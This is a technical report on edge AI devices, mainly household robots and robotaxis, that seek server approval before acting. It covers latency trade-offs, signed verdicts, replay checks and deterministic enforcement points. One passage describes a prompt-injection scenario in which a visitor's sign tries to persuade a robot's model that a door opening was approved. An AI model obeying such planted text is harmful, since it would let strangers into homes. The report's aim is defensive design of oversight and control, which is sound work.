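# Server approval of behaviour in edge AI devices: how it works and what it costs in latency, privacy and reliability

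## What it means for a device to ask a server before acting

An edge AI device, such as a household robot, drone or driverless car, runs artificial intelligence on its own hardware, near the people or things it acts on. It normally chooses an action and carries it out. Under server approval, it sends the chosen action to a remote service and waits for an answer before acting. This lets the operator set and enforce rules for all its machines in one place, but it adds some delay, sends data off the device, and makes the device depend on a network link and a shared server.

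In this report, a proposed behaviour is an action or short plan that the device has chosen but not yet carried out. The approval server is the remote service, automated or staffed, that evaluates proposed behaviours and returns a decision, called the verdict. The enforcement point is the component on the device that blocks a behaviour unless a valid verdict covers it.

If a company had 10,000 household robots and each sent 200 requests a day, the server would receive 2 million requests a day, or about 23 a second on average.

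### One request from start to finish

One robot in this invented fleet is clearing up a kitchen, and its on-board model plans to carry a pot of hot water from the hob to the sink. The design has to keep that plan from reaching the motors until the server approves it. In *CRAFT* (2026), a framework for running robots on long jobs, the planning components can propose actions, but only a separate supervisor can send commands to the motors. Without some such separation, the approval step would work only if the model waited for the server's answer, and the model is what the server has to check.

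*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) describes two gates that a robot's AI model cannot bypass. A decision gate rejects a bad plan before the robot commits to it, and an action gate limits or alters the low-level motor commands just before they take effect. A remote server suits the decision gate because it can judge a plan such as "carry the pot to the sink" once. The arm makes small corrections along the way too quickly for a network round trip, so those need a local check, a safety test that runs on the device without a connection.

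The contents of the request depend on the information needed to judge the action. The judging models in *EMBGuard* (2026) take the proposed action and a camera image from just before it, and return the type of risk and the hazard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which deals mainly with software agents, adds a record of who delegated the task and where the instruction came from. The source of the instruction could change the verdict on the pot, because the owner may have asked for a clear kitchen, or the robot may have read the instruction off a piece of packaging.

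The server can judge an action in stages. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a control system for mixed fleets of AI agents, first checks each action against explicit rules, then examines its content and origin, and assesses its meaning in later stages. It can allow the action, refuse it, allow it with conditions, or pass it to a person. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) uses nearly the same four outcomes and gives an example of conditional approval. A request to move and handle an object may be approved unchanged in simulation, but on a real robot only with a lower speed, a restricted corridor and a compulsory margin around obstacles.

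When the verdict reaches the robot, the enforcement point confirms that the verdict is genuine, up to date and about this plan. The local check then tests the plan against the current scene, since a child may have walked in while the request was in transit. An "allow" verdict permits the behaviour but does not require it, so the local check can still stop the robot.

Whether a device can wait for approval depends on two durations. The response time runs from forming the request to having a checked verdict on the device. The available waiting time is how long the device can safely delay the behaviour. If the response time is longer, the device needs a fallback, which is what it does when no valid verdict arrives in time. It fails open if it goes ahead anyway and fails closed if it refuses. The robot can leave a pot on a cold hob for several minutes, but it has much less time once the pot is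 in its gripper, and freezing may then be the wrong fallback.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls for a record of every decision, including those that stop an action. Such a record doesn't prove what the robot did, because the decision is a message and the robot's movement is a separate event. *CRAFT* applies this to cancellations and does not accept the robot's acknowledgement as proof that it has stopped.

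### Remote driving, remote models and monitoring

Server approval differs from remote driving, in which a person at a distance controls the vehicle's motion. Companies differ on whether to permit remote driving. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told US Senator Edward Markey that staff at Aurora, a driverless trucking company, can send a truck information and advice but cannot drive it. Tesla replied to the same inquiry that its staff can take direct control as a last resort, only at 2 mph or less, and that the vehicle is then limited to 10 mph. The distinction also has legal consequences. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), California's Senate Bill 1246 sets rules on where remote drivers are located and how they are licensed, and most of the law takes effect in July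 2028.

Another arrangement puts the device's main model on the server. In *RoboArena* (2025), a system for comparing robot control models across many sites, remote servers run the models, and the computer beside each robot runs only a light client program. The RoboArena team found the extra delay negligible for the static manipulation tasks it typically evaluates. Such a robot can't propose its own actions for approval, and it receives no new actions if the link drops. A device under server approval keeps its own model, so it can still do anything that doesn't need approval.

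Monitoring after the fact lets the device act and checks for problems later. It adds no delay, but it cannot undo an action such as pouring hot water. Roboticists call the alternative runtime shielding. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes it as a separate safety mechanism that intercepts a candidate action and alters or overrides it before the robot performs it. Server approval is similar, except that the decision is made at the other end of a network connection. This has drawbacks, particularly when a person makes the decision. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns that referring too many decisions to people can overwhelm them and introduce delay.

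### Server, device or both

The first reason to decide on the server is control of the rules. In *OpenAgentFlow*, an operator installs a rule once in a central store, and it applies to every matching action without changes to any agent's code, model or prompt. If the company with 10,000 robots in the hypothetical example learns that a certain kettle has a loose lid, it can forbid lifting that kettle without waiting for every robot's software to be updated.

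The server can also run a larger model to judge the device's actions. *RoboSafe* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model from Google, to check the actions of household agents. The main experiments took place in a simulator, so they are evidence of how well such a model judges actions, but not of how it would perform over a home internet connection. Rüb and Gerhards (2026) point out in *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge* that the microcontrollers in cheap devices typically have less than 512 kilobytes of working memory, far too little for a generative model. A cloud service can offer models with many billions of parameters and upgrade them centrally.

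Kurshan, Xie and Franzon (2025) argue in *3D Guard-Layer* for deciding on the device. They say that edge AI systems mostly rely on cloud services for safety because their own resources are limited, and that this slows the response to an attack. Many attacks also come through the communication channel, so an attacker who jams or floods the link can cut off the protection just when the device needs it. They propose a second layer of silicon, stacked with the main AI chip or placed beneath it. This layer monitors the chip's behaviour, inputs, and power and heat sensors, and it holds backup models called shadow models. If the layer detects that an attacker has compromised the main model, a shadow model takes over without needing a connection.

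3D Guard-Layer is a proposed design, and Kurshan and colleagues report no test of a working chip. They estimate that it would add 3.75% to the manufacturing cost of mid-range and high-end systems and close to 60% to that of the cheapest. The design is mainly meant to protect the AI system from attacks, which is a narrower problem than deciding whether a robot should lift a pot, but the argument about delay and lost links still applies. The shadow models would still coordinate with cloud systems to learn about new kinds of attack, so the design is not wholly local.

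Industrial practice offers another reason to let the device decide without asking a server. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that safety standards demand deterministic behaviour while AI perception is probabilistic, and they build their low-latency safety system at the edge (*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*). A variable network delay would make determinism harder to achieve.

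Judging locally is not always faster than asking a server. Rüb and Gerhards estimate that a small language model on a capable device takes from 200 milliseconds to several seconds to reason out a response, and that a trip to the cloud adds roughly 100 milliseconds to a second. These ranges overlap, though the second excludes the server's own computing time. The device is clearly faster for simple reflexes, which they estimate take under 10 milliseconds. Speed alone is therefore enough reason to keep a rule like "stop if something touches the arm" on the device, while either the device or the server could judge a question like "is this a sensible thing to do with hot water?"

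Splitting the decision between device and server is meant to use each for what it does well. Rüb and Gerhards propose an architecture with two variants. The autonomous variant runs a small language model on hardware costing about $50 to $200 or more, and keeps working offline. The tethered variant uses a microcontroller costing $2 to $10, which handles immediate safety reactions and sends harder questions to the cloud. In both, a fixed layer of non-AI logic checks every action before the device executes it, whether the action came from the local model or the cloud. This layer would stop a command to overheat a boiler, for instance, or to swing a robotic arm outside its safe limits.

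The tethered variant goes further than server approval, because the cloud does the complex reasoning as well as any judging. The fixed layer is the part that also applies to server approval, since it gives the device a veto that no remote mistake can remove, and engineers can inspect it far more easily than a neural network. Rüb and Gerhards evaluate the design conceptually, using examples from farming, factory maintenance and the home, and leave testing of the fixed layer to future work.

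In other designs, the device need not wait for a central server to approve each action. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) keeps policies and rule versions in central services but places the gates that apply them beside the agent. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses a nearby server for the heavy computation of predicting what each candidate action would lead to. The resulting ranking can improve the robot's choice, but the server cannot forbid an action. The robot uses the latest ranking it has without waiting for a new one, and if that ranking is too old or the link fails, it continues under its on-board safety filter.

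For machines that can hurt people, splitting approval between a server and a fixed layer on the device looks like the most defensible starting point. The server has no data on what changed in the room during the last half-second, and the fixed layer cannot include a rule written this morning. Requiring both to approve a behaviour lets either one block it, but also causes more needless refusals, since each will sometimes be wrong. None of these papers measures that increase on a working fleet.

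### Robotaxi remote assistance

The closest system in wide use is remote assistance for driverless vehicles, in which remote staff answer a vehicle's queries without driving it. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is the largest example. Riders can hail its driverless cars in about 15 cities, according to PhillyVoice's *After testing in Philly for more than a year* (2026). Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had around 70 assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The fleet has since grown; two recalls in November covered 4,488 vehicles, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

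A session begins when the vehicle encounters something ambiguous and sends a request. Software matches the request with an available agent who holds the right certification. Tasks range from simple ones, such as checking whether the cabin is clean, to more involved ones, such as suggesting a path around an obstacle. A message takes a median of 150 milliseconds each way to centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote in his reply to Markey that the whole exchange, including the agent's thinking time, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The vehicle keeps driving and making decisions throughout. It resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers, and it can reject the agent's answer.

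Two smaller operators come closer to having a remote agent approve what the vehicle does. When a Motional vehicle encounters unusual traffic controls in a pickup area, it stops safely and sends an agent its situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another. If nobody can resolve the problem remotely, the vehicle stays in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for when it cannot safely continue. May Mobility's agents can approve choices that would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. According to both companies' letters, the vehicle can still decline to carry out what the agent approved.

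That last feature is compatible with strict approval, where a local check may also stop an approved behaviour. But a strict design requires a verdict for certain behaviours regardless of the device's confidence, whereas a robotaxi asks when its own software finds the situation unclear. A strict design also holds the behaviour until the verdict arrives and treats a refusal as final, whereas Waymo's vehicles may proceed without an answer or against the advice. Motional's stopped vehicle does appear to wait, but its own software also determines when to ask. These descriptions of the robotaxis come from the companies themselves, although Waymo says that the certification firm TÜV SÜD audited its programme in 2025 and considered whether the work was assistance or remote driving.

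A vehicle that chooses when to ask a server has no reason to ask about something it fails to recognise, a weakness that Waymo's November recalls seem to illustrate. Tiền Phong reports that eleven Waymo vehicles entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, without collisions or injuries. In eight of those cases, the software had failed to correctly recognise a closure marked by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. California then banned the company's robotaxis from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway service nationwide, according to Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

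Compulsory approval would not necessarily have caught these cases. A rule to ask before entering a closed lane fails in the same way if the vehicle must first notice the closure. The trigger has to be something the device can establish even when it misjudges the scene, such as its position on a map of reported roadworks.

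## Choosing which behaviours need the server's approval

Household robots make far more decisions than a server could approve. If all 10,000 robots in the invented fleet were moving, and each corrected its arm 20 times a second and asked for approval every time, the server would receive 200,000 requests a second. The example allows for an average of 23 requests a second, so the company has to choose which behaviours justify a request.

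The robots clean, fetch things, answer the door and help residents who need care. They connect over home internet to the company's server, which runs a larger model and holds safety rules drawn from incidents in every home. The server also holds records the household has agreed to share, such as a list of expected visitors or a care plan.

### Four questions and four classes

Engineers should first check how long the behaviour can wait for approval. If that is less than the server's response time, the device has to decide locally, however serious the behaviour. The estimate should be the shortest wait that the behaviour might realistically allow, because urgent cases allow less time than the average. Engineers can sometimes gain time by having the robot ask earlier, for example before it picks up the pot of hot water.

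The company then asks whether anyone can undo the behaviour. A robot can vacuum a carpet again, but a swallowed tablet is hard to take back. When mistakes are easy to reverse, checking the behaviour afterwards is usually enough.

A request is also worth making only if there is reason to expect a better answer from the server. The server may have information that the device lacks, such as a new safety rule or a change of prescription, or it may run a model that makes fewer mistakes. Otherwise, the request adds delay without improving the decision.

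The last question is how sensitive the data is. A floor plan reveals less than a picture of someone being helped out of bed. A server inside the home is one way to reduce the exposure. *Edge Computing and its Application in Robotics* (Tahir and Parasuraman, 2025) describes designs in which a smart-home gateway receives models trained in the cloud and runs them for the robots in the house. An approval server on such a gateway could keep the pictures at home and answer sooner, but it would have only the rules the company last sent it.

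The answers lead to four classes:

- Decide locally, when the device can't wait or the server has nothing useful to add.
- Act under an advance approval, when the company can state safe limits beforehand and the verdict doesn't depend on the details of the moment. The approval covers a class of behaviours and expires after a set time.
- Ask and wait, when a mistake would be hard to undo, the device has time, and the server can judge this particular case better.
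- Ask a person, when the decision turns on consent or professional judgement, or when an automated server would still make too many serious mistakes.

If a request for approval would contain sensitive data, that is a reason not to send it, and it can move a borderline behaviour from the third class to one of the first two. If a mistake could injure someone, the behaviour should stay in the third class and the company should put less data in the request.

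The device must also be able to determine which class applies. Waymo's closed-lane incidents showed that it is dangerous for a trigger to depend on understanding the scene. For the robots, the company can make physical commands, such as releasing the door lock or opening the medicine drawer, trigger the compulsory requests. The enforcement point can detect those commands even if the robot's model has misidentified the person at the door.

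### Sorting five household behaviours

The waiting times in this table are invented, except the cup's, which follows from the height of a worktop.

| Behaviour | Available waiting time | Can anyone undo it? | What the server adds | Data sent | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching a falling cup | Under half a second | No | Nothing in time | Image of the kitchen | Decide locally |
| Vacuuming | Hours | Mostly | Fleet-wide rules on what to avoid | Floor plan | Advance approval |
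| Opening the front door to a visitor | About a minute | Not once the visitor is inside | Expected visitors, reports of fraud | Visitor's face, signs of who is home | Ask and wait |
| Handing over medicine | Several minutes | Not once swallowed | Current prescription, doses already given | Health records | Ask and wait |
| Lifting a person | Minutes before the lift, almost none during it | No | A trained person's judgement | Images of the body, care plan | Ask a person |

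A cup that slips off a 90-centimetre worktop hits the floor in about 0.43 seconds, and the robot's arm needs most of that time to move. A bad catch and a broken cup are both irreversible, so irreversibility isn't a reason to wait for the server's approval in this case. A local limit on how fast the arm may move near people is the right protection.

A robot needs one approval for a whole vacuuming job, with limits such as which rooms and hours are allowed. When the robot proposes a dose of medicine, the server compares it with the current prescription and passes any mismatch to a pharmacist or carer. The robot's own copy of the prescription may be out of date, and better vision would not correct that.

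Lifting a person changes class partway through. A carer approves the start of the lift after speaking to the resident. Once the robot's arms are bearing the resident's weight, balance and grip have to stay under local control, and the robot must be able to lower the resident safely without approval.

### How a review of cloud control divides the work

Most published guidance is about where to run a computation, not which acts need permission. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reviews research from 2012 to 2026 on machines that rely partly on the cloud for control. It places joint stabilisation, collision avoidance, emergency stops and fallback on the device or a computer close to it. The cloud handles long-range planning, trains perception models and maintains digital twins, which are software copies of a machine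 or site. The cloud and regional computers can share fleet coordination and audit records. Trajectory planning can run at any level from a nearby computer to the cloud, depending on the deadline.

Ali and colleagues' timing test adds up the time to sense, upload, compute, download and apply a command, and requires the total to fit within the deadline with high probability. If it doesn't, the cloud should stay out of the fast control loop and instead supply a local controller with reference paths, limits or updated policies. Sending limits ahead is close to approving behaviour in advance. They also want a robot to be able to reject a cloud command that arrives late, breaks a safety limit or conflicts with its own sensor readings.

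The placement table is expert judgement, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The review is narrative and doesn't pool results, because the studies use different machines, delays and measures. It ranks evidence in five levels: mathematical analysis, simulation, prototypes and testbeds, field trials, and certified services. It includes some field evidence, such as sea trials of cloud-based mission control for uncrewed boats. However, the evidence for buildings is mostly simulations and pilots, and the evidence for healthcare is mostly monitoring studies, with little work on systems that act on what they measure.

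Adding up the delays shows why fast functions should stay local, so the case needs little field evidence. Other recent work divides functions the same way. In *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (2026), a cloud model names the target and a rough destination, and the on-board controller plans the motion and keeps it safe. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* keeps its safety filter and stop controller on the robot because they need little compute and can't tolerate delay.

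The review is less helpful for the front door, where the decision can easily wait long enough to pass the timing test. Passing that test doesn't show that the server would judge the visitor better than the robot would. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, separates the two issues, concluding that reasoning in the cloud should not imply authority to execute.

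### Robots that learn when to consult the cloud

A robot can learn when the server's answer is worth requesting, rather than follow a fixed list. *Unified Local-Cloud Decision-Making via Reinforcement Learning* (Sengupta, Shangguan and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, UniLCD, which has a small navigation model on the robot and a large one on a server. At each step, a routing module takes in compressed features of the camera image and the robot's recent actions, then either accepts the small model's action or sends the features to the server for a better one.

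The routing module learns by trial and error. Its reward is the geometric mean of four scores (for staying near the path, moving quickly, saving energy and avoiding extreme actions), minus a large penalty for a collision. Because the scores are multiplied together, a very low one makes the whole reward low, so the robot can't make up for wandering off its path by saving energy.

Sengupta and colleagues tested UniLCD in a simulator, on crowded routes of up to 40 metres. The small model alone never completed a route successfully. The large model succeeded in 93.3% of runs but used 36.5 joules per metre and made only 7 decisions a second. UniLCD matched that success rate with 2.9 joules per metre and 26 decisions a second. Part of the energy saving came from sending features instead of whole images; with whole images, UniLCD used 7.8 joules per metre and succeeded in 83.3% of runs. The team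 named real-world trials as the next step. Ohn-Bar (2025) wrote in *Smarter AI, fewer resources* that work was under way to build UniLCD into Red Hat OpenShift, a platform for deploying software, to support large-scale use.

Two later systems hand over control for a stretch of the task instead of choosing again at every step. *Know When to Escalate* (Zhang, Xiang and Fleming, 2026) uses a critic, a language model that estimates whether the local model is still reliable. Control passes to the cloud when the estimate falls below one threshold and returns when it rises above a higher one, which prevents rapid switching. On 120 simulated rearrangement tasks, the local model succeeded 64.2% of the time, the cloud model 91.7% and the combination 92.5%, with about a quarter of action requests going to the cloud. The median gap between actions fell from 4.61 seconds with the cloud alone to 0.80 seconds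 with the combination. These timings are better than a household robot would achieve, because the "local" model ran on data-centre processors that no such robot carries. To save time, the system can also call the cloud before the critic has finished and discard the answer if it isn't needed, but in a home this would still send data out of the house.

*VLA Handover* (Nishio, 2026) calls the server only when the robot's small model seems likely to fail. It predicts failure when the scene looks unlike those in the model's past successes and repeated samples of the model's next actions also disagree. On one set of simulated object-handling tasks, the small model succeeded 83.8% of the time, the server model 96.8% and the combination 94.4%, with 77% fewer requests than using the server throughout. Nishio estimates that this would let one server support about 12 robots instead of two. Timing the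 switch is difficult, because switching too early sends unnecessary requests, while switching too late may leave the object dropped out of reach. On one of the four task sets, the combination succeeded much less often than the server model. The simulator also paused while the robot waited for the server, so slow answers could not cause accidents in these tests.

Other researchers have tried to make delay less harmful. *ActECC* (2026) studies when a robot should request its next batch of actions if the cloud's delay varies. The system in *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) never stops to wait and combines older results from the cloud with the robot's current view. It was tested in a small trial on a real robot.

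All these systems use the server to get a better action, and none lets it refuse one. In UniLCD and the two handover systems, software judging the robot's own situation also determines when to ask the server, which is the weakness already seen in the robotaxis. UniLCD reduces this weakness somewhat because its routing module learns from collisions rather than from the small model's confidence, but that helps only in scenes like those it was trained on. For server approval, a learned trigger seems safe to use for adding requests to the compulsory list, but it shouldn't remove any.

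### A rule for borderline cases

*Edge-Native Embodied Intelligence for Action-Aware Wireless Edge Networks* (2026) comes closest to weighing the reasons for asking against each other. Its robot handles familiar, low-risk situations itself and requests help only when its uncertainty could matter to an imminent action, to safety or to progress on the task. The rule below is this report's own and adds the costs of asking. It applies only if the device has time to wait. The device should ask when:

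(local error rate − server error rate) × harm > delay cost + exposure cost + expected fallback cost

The harm is the average damage from one wrong decision. The expected fallback cost is the chance that no valid verdict arrives in time, multiplied by the cost of what the device then does. All costs are per request and in the same units.

Suppose that the household robot misjudges 2% of visitors when it decides alone, that the server misjudges 0.5%, and that each wrong decision does 100 units of harm. Asking the server then prevents an average of 1.5 units of harm per visitor. If delay adds 0.2 units, exposure 0.5 and expected fallback 0.055, asking adds 0.755 units in total. The robot should ask, because doing so reduces harm by a net 0.745 units. These numbers are invented, so the useful result is how far each can change before the answer does.

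| Input | Value in the example | The robot should stop asking if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Local error rate | 2% | below 1.255% |
| Server error rate | 0.5% | above 1.245% |
| Harm | 100 | below about 50.3 |
| Delay cost | 0.2 | above 0.945 |
| Exposure cost | 0.5 | above 1.245 |
| Expected fallback cost | 0.055 | above 0.8 |

The result depends most on the local error rate and the harm. If both fall by a quarter, to 1.5% and 75, the gain falls to 0.75 and asking the server is no longer quite worth it. The expected fallback cost would have to rise more than fourteenfold to have the same effect. A company with limited time for testing should therefore start by measuring how often its robots are wrong about visitors.

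An average error rate can hide where the server helps, though. Suppose half the visitors are people the resident has registered, and the robot is wrong about 0.4% of them and 3.6% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is still 2%. If the server is wrong 0.5% of the time with both groups, asking it about registered visitors raises the error rate by 0.1 percentage points, while asking about strangers lowers it by 3.1. The company should give advance approval for registered visitors and have the robot ask about the rest. The robot would need a dependable way to tell the groups apart, such as a code on the visitor's phone, because with face recognition it could mistake a stranger for a registered visitor and skip the server's check when it was needed.

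The rule also treats all wrong decisions alike. Letting in a burglar and leaving a nurse on the doorstep do very different amounts of harm, so the calculation should estimate the harm from each separately and add the two. The calculation also shouldn't override a requirement for consent. The resident still has to agree to being lifted, however accurate the robot becomes at judging when lifting the resident is safe.

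## The request, the verdict and the check on the device

When a robot sends the server a request about a visitor, it has to verify that the verdict is genuine and applies to the person now at the door. The request and the verdict must therefore contain enough detail for the enforcement point to make both checks.

In this example, a heating engineer rings the bell at a home with a robot from the invented fleet. The resident booked the visit but hasn't registered her as a regular visitor, so the robot must request the server's approval before it unlocks the door. The times and values below are also invented.

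### What the robot sends

| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | Robot 4127, with its digital signature | Tells the server which household's records apply |
| Request number | A random number that the robot uses only once | Ties the verdict to this request |
| Proposed behaviour | Unlock a door | Tells the server which rules to apply |
| Parameters | Front door, 30 seconds | Fix the details of the behaviour |
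| Relevant state | Visitor's booking code; one person on the step since 14:00:00; resident at home | Gives the facts on which the verdict depends |
| Time | 14:00:00 | Shows how old those facts are |
| Deadline | 14:00:45 | Lets the server drop a request that it can't answer in time |
| Rule version | 412 | Gives the newest rules the robot knows about |

A 128-bit request number is long enough to be unique in practice. If the fleet sent 2 million requests a day for ten years, the chance of any two sharing a number would be less than one in ten billion billion. A counter would also work, but the robot would have to keep the count through a power cut, or it might reuse numbers and accept old verdicts.

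The relevant state is the hardest field to design. It should contain the facts that would alter the verdict if they changed, in a form the robot can recheck. A photograph may help the server judge the visitor, but it is hard to compare with a later one because no two camera frames are identical. The number of people on the step is easier to recheck. If the robot lists too many facts, it will reject good verdicts because of irrelevant changes, such as a light coming on in the hall, and reveal more about the household than the decision requires.

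### What the server returns

The server allows the robot to unlock the door on two conditions. The robot must lock it again after 10 seconds instead of 30, and the same person must still be on the step. Conditions should only narrow what the robot proposed. The robot has to propose any different behaviour, such as talking to the visitor through the closed door, in a new request.

The verdict expires 20 seconds after the robot sends the request. The robot measures this with its own timer, so an error in its clock can't extend the approval. Counting from the verdict's arrival instead would let an attacker delay the verdict and still deliver it with the full 20 seconds left.

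To identify the behaviour it has approved, the server includes a digest, which is a short code computed from a longer text:

digest = H(device identity, behaviour, parameters, relevant state)

H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte digest from text of any length. Changing a single character produces a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest. The robot and the server must write the fields in exactly the same format. If one writes "30 s" and the other writes "30.0 s", their digests will differ and the robot will reject a valid approval.

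The server then copies the request number into the verdict, adds the version of the rules it applied, and signs the whole message with a private key. Each robot stores the matching public key, which can verify a signature but can't create one. This matters because anyone who owns or steals a robot can take it apart. If all 10,000 robots instead shared one secret key with the server, anyone who extracted it from one robot could forge verdicts for the rest.

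An encrypted connection keeps the messages private in transit, but it doesn't replace the signature. A gateway in the home might decrypt a verdict and store it before passing it on, and the robot would still need the signature to check that nobody had altered it.

### Checking the verdict

The enforcement point keeps the door locked while it works through these checks:

1. It verifies the signature with the server's public key. This catches forged verdicts and genuine ones that someone has altered, for example by changing "refuse" to "allow".
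2. It looks for the request number among the requests still awaiting an answer, then removes it from that list. This prevents replay, in which someone records an old approval and sends it again.
3. It checks its timer against the expiry. This catches approvals that arrive too late.
4. It computes the digest again, using the command that is now waiting to run and the state it recorded when it asked. This prevents substitution, such as getting approval for the front door and then opening the garage.
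5. It confirms that the server used rules at least as new as version 412, and that the robot can enforce every condition. A server running an old copy of the rules might otherwise approve something the company has since forbidden.
6. It compares the current state with the state in the request and runs the local check. This catches a situation that has changed since the robot asked.
7. It releases the command once and applies the conditions.

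If any check fails, the robot treats the verdict as missing. The enforcement point must verify the signature before it removes the request number. Otherwise, an attacker who learned the number could cancel the request by sending a message without a valid signature.

None of these checks shows that the server made the right decision. A signature proves only who issued the verdict.

### When the visitor changes

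At 14:00:03, while the robot waits for the verdict, the engineer walks back to her van for a tool bag. A stranger steps up to the door at 14:00:05, and the verdict arrives a second later.

The signature is valid, the robot is still waiting for a verdict on that request number, and the approval has 14 seconds left. The digest matches because the robot still plans to unlock the front door. The server used the current rules, and the robot can enforce both conditions. The verdict passes the first five checks, but if the robot made no further checks, it would let the stranger in on a genuine approval.

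The sixth check detects the change. A sensor recorded an empty step between 14:00:03 and 14:00:05, so it is no longer true that one person has been there since 14:00:00. The enforcement point discards the verdict and keeps the door locked. The robot can send a new request about the stranger, with a new number and description of the state.

A shorter expiry would not have solved this. The engineer left three seconds after the request, and the verdict took six seconds to arrive. With an expiry short enough to rule out her leaving in the meantime, the robot would have rejected the verdict even if she had stayed on the step. Expiry limits how long an unnoticed change can do damage, but the robot still has to check for changes.

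The sensor also has to detect the overlap if the stranger arrives before the engineer leaves. It could do this by counting people, whereas a sensor that detects only whether somebody is present would record no gap. A stronger design would require the visitor to show a code just before the bolt moves, and the code would change each time so that a photograph of it is useless. Even then, the engineer could hold the door open for someone behind her, which the messages cannot prevent.

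There is also a short gap between the robot's last check of the doorstep and the moment the bolt moves. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The robot can shorten the gap by checking the state last, and it can keep checking after the behaviour starts. If a second person appears while the door is unlocked but still shut, the robot can lock it again. A robot carrying hot water needs to keep checking for a child all the way to the sink.

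### Why the check belongs outside the AI model

If the robot relied on its AI model to interpret and apply the verdict, a visitor might fool the model by holding up a sign saying that the server has approved the visit, because the model also reads text from its surroundings. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the material that an AI model reads. Ordinary software that verifies a signature isn't vulnerable to this, because words on a sign can't produce a valid signature.

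Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, published in September 2026, advises assuming that prompt injection will happen. The model's output should recommend actions but never authorise them. A deterministic mediator, a component that applies fixed rules and is not an AI model, decides which recommendations go ahead. It permits only listed actions, restricts their parameters and frequency, and releases credentials only after approval.

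For the front door, the credential could be the key that operates an electronic lock. If only the enforcement point holds the key, a misled model can issue a command to open the door but cannot open it. The enforcement point should also build the request from the command that is waiting to run and, where possible, take the state directly from the sensors. If the model wrote the request, the request could describe a harmless behaviour while a different one was waiting to run, or state that the engineer was still there after she had left.

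Microsoft cautions that a mediator limits what the model can do but doesn't make every permitted action safe. For irreversible or high-consequence actions, the company recommends independent approval, an interlock (a device that physically prevents an unsafe action) or fail-safe behaviour. An approval server can provide the independent approval as long as it doesn't simply repeat the model's reasoning.

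The mediator needs protection too, because people can tamper with a machine in their home. Microsoft addresses this with attestation, in which the device produces hardware-rooted evidence of the software it is running. The device keeps access to sensitive assets, such as keys and model weights, only while fresh evidence matches the approved state. An approval server could require the same evidence before answering, so that it doesn't approve behaviours for a robot whose enforcement point someone has removed. However, attestation wouldn't reveal that someone had rewired the lock, and it can't stop a misled model from misusing its permitted functions.

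Microsoft's guidance also covers devices that lose their connection, which must verify and enforce locally because they can't receive live policy updates. The robot can still check signatures offline because it already has the public key. But revocations can't reach it while it is offline, which is a good reason to keep expiry times short. The guidance describes a design and reports no tests of it.

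*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a mediator of this kind, built and tested for software agents on a developer's computer, not for robots. AgentWall intercepts an agent's proposed action before it reaches the computer and checks it against a written policy, which can allow the action, deny it or require the user's approval. For example, the default policy allows an agent to read files in its project folder, denies access to stored passwords and keys, and requires approval before the agent installs software with administrator rights. A separate component carries out permitted actions, and AgentWall logs each decision.

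The evaluation consisted of 14 scripted tests on a Mac, and AgentWall made the expected decision in 13. In the other, it should have asked the user whether the agent could delete a temporary folder. It refused instead, because the command began with the same characters as a forbidden command to delete everything on the disk. The mistake was on the safe side, but it shows the danger of matching rules against raw text. A robot's request is easier to judge accurately if the behaviour, the door and the duration are in separate fields.

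Two of the tests are directly relevant to a robot's enforcement point. In one, the script issued 35 commands within a minute against a limit of 30, and AgentWall allowed the first 30 and denied the rest. A similar limit would stop a faulty robot from repeatedly unlocking a door. In the other, a new rule took effect during a session without a restart. An enforcement point that can do the same could apply an urgent ban even to a behaviour the server had just approved.

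Decisions took 0.198 milliseconds on average and 0.745 at most, which is negligible beside the 100 milliseconds or more that Rüb and Gerhards estimate for a trip to the cloud. These times cover only the comparison with local rules, not a signature check, a network trip or a person's answer.

The evaluation did not test whether an agent could bypass AgentWall, which is the most important question about placement. The script sent its commands straight to AgentWall, so the tests show only what happens to commands that reach it. Aravind acknowledges that protection weakens if significant actions can take another route. On a robot, the other routes might include a maintenance port, a phone app or a mode for teaching the arm new movements. Engineers would need to list every path to the motors and the lock, then either close it or route it through the enforcement point.

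The enforcement point is also the natural place to keep a log, since it handles the request, the verdict and the command. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends permission gates at the point of action and tamper-evident logs throughout. One way to make a log tamper-evident is to include in each entry a digest of the previous one. To hide a change to an old entry, someone would then have to recompute all the later ones, and a copy of a recent digest on the server would still expose the change.

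### India's signed permissions for drones

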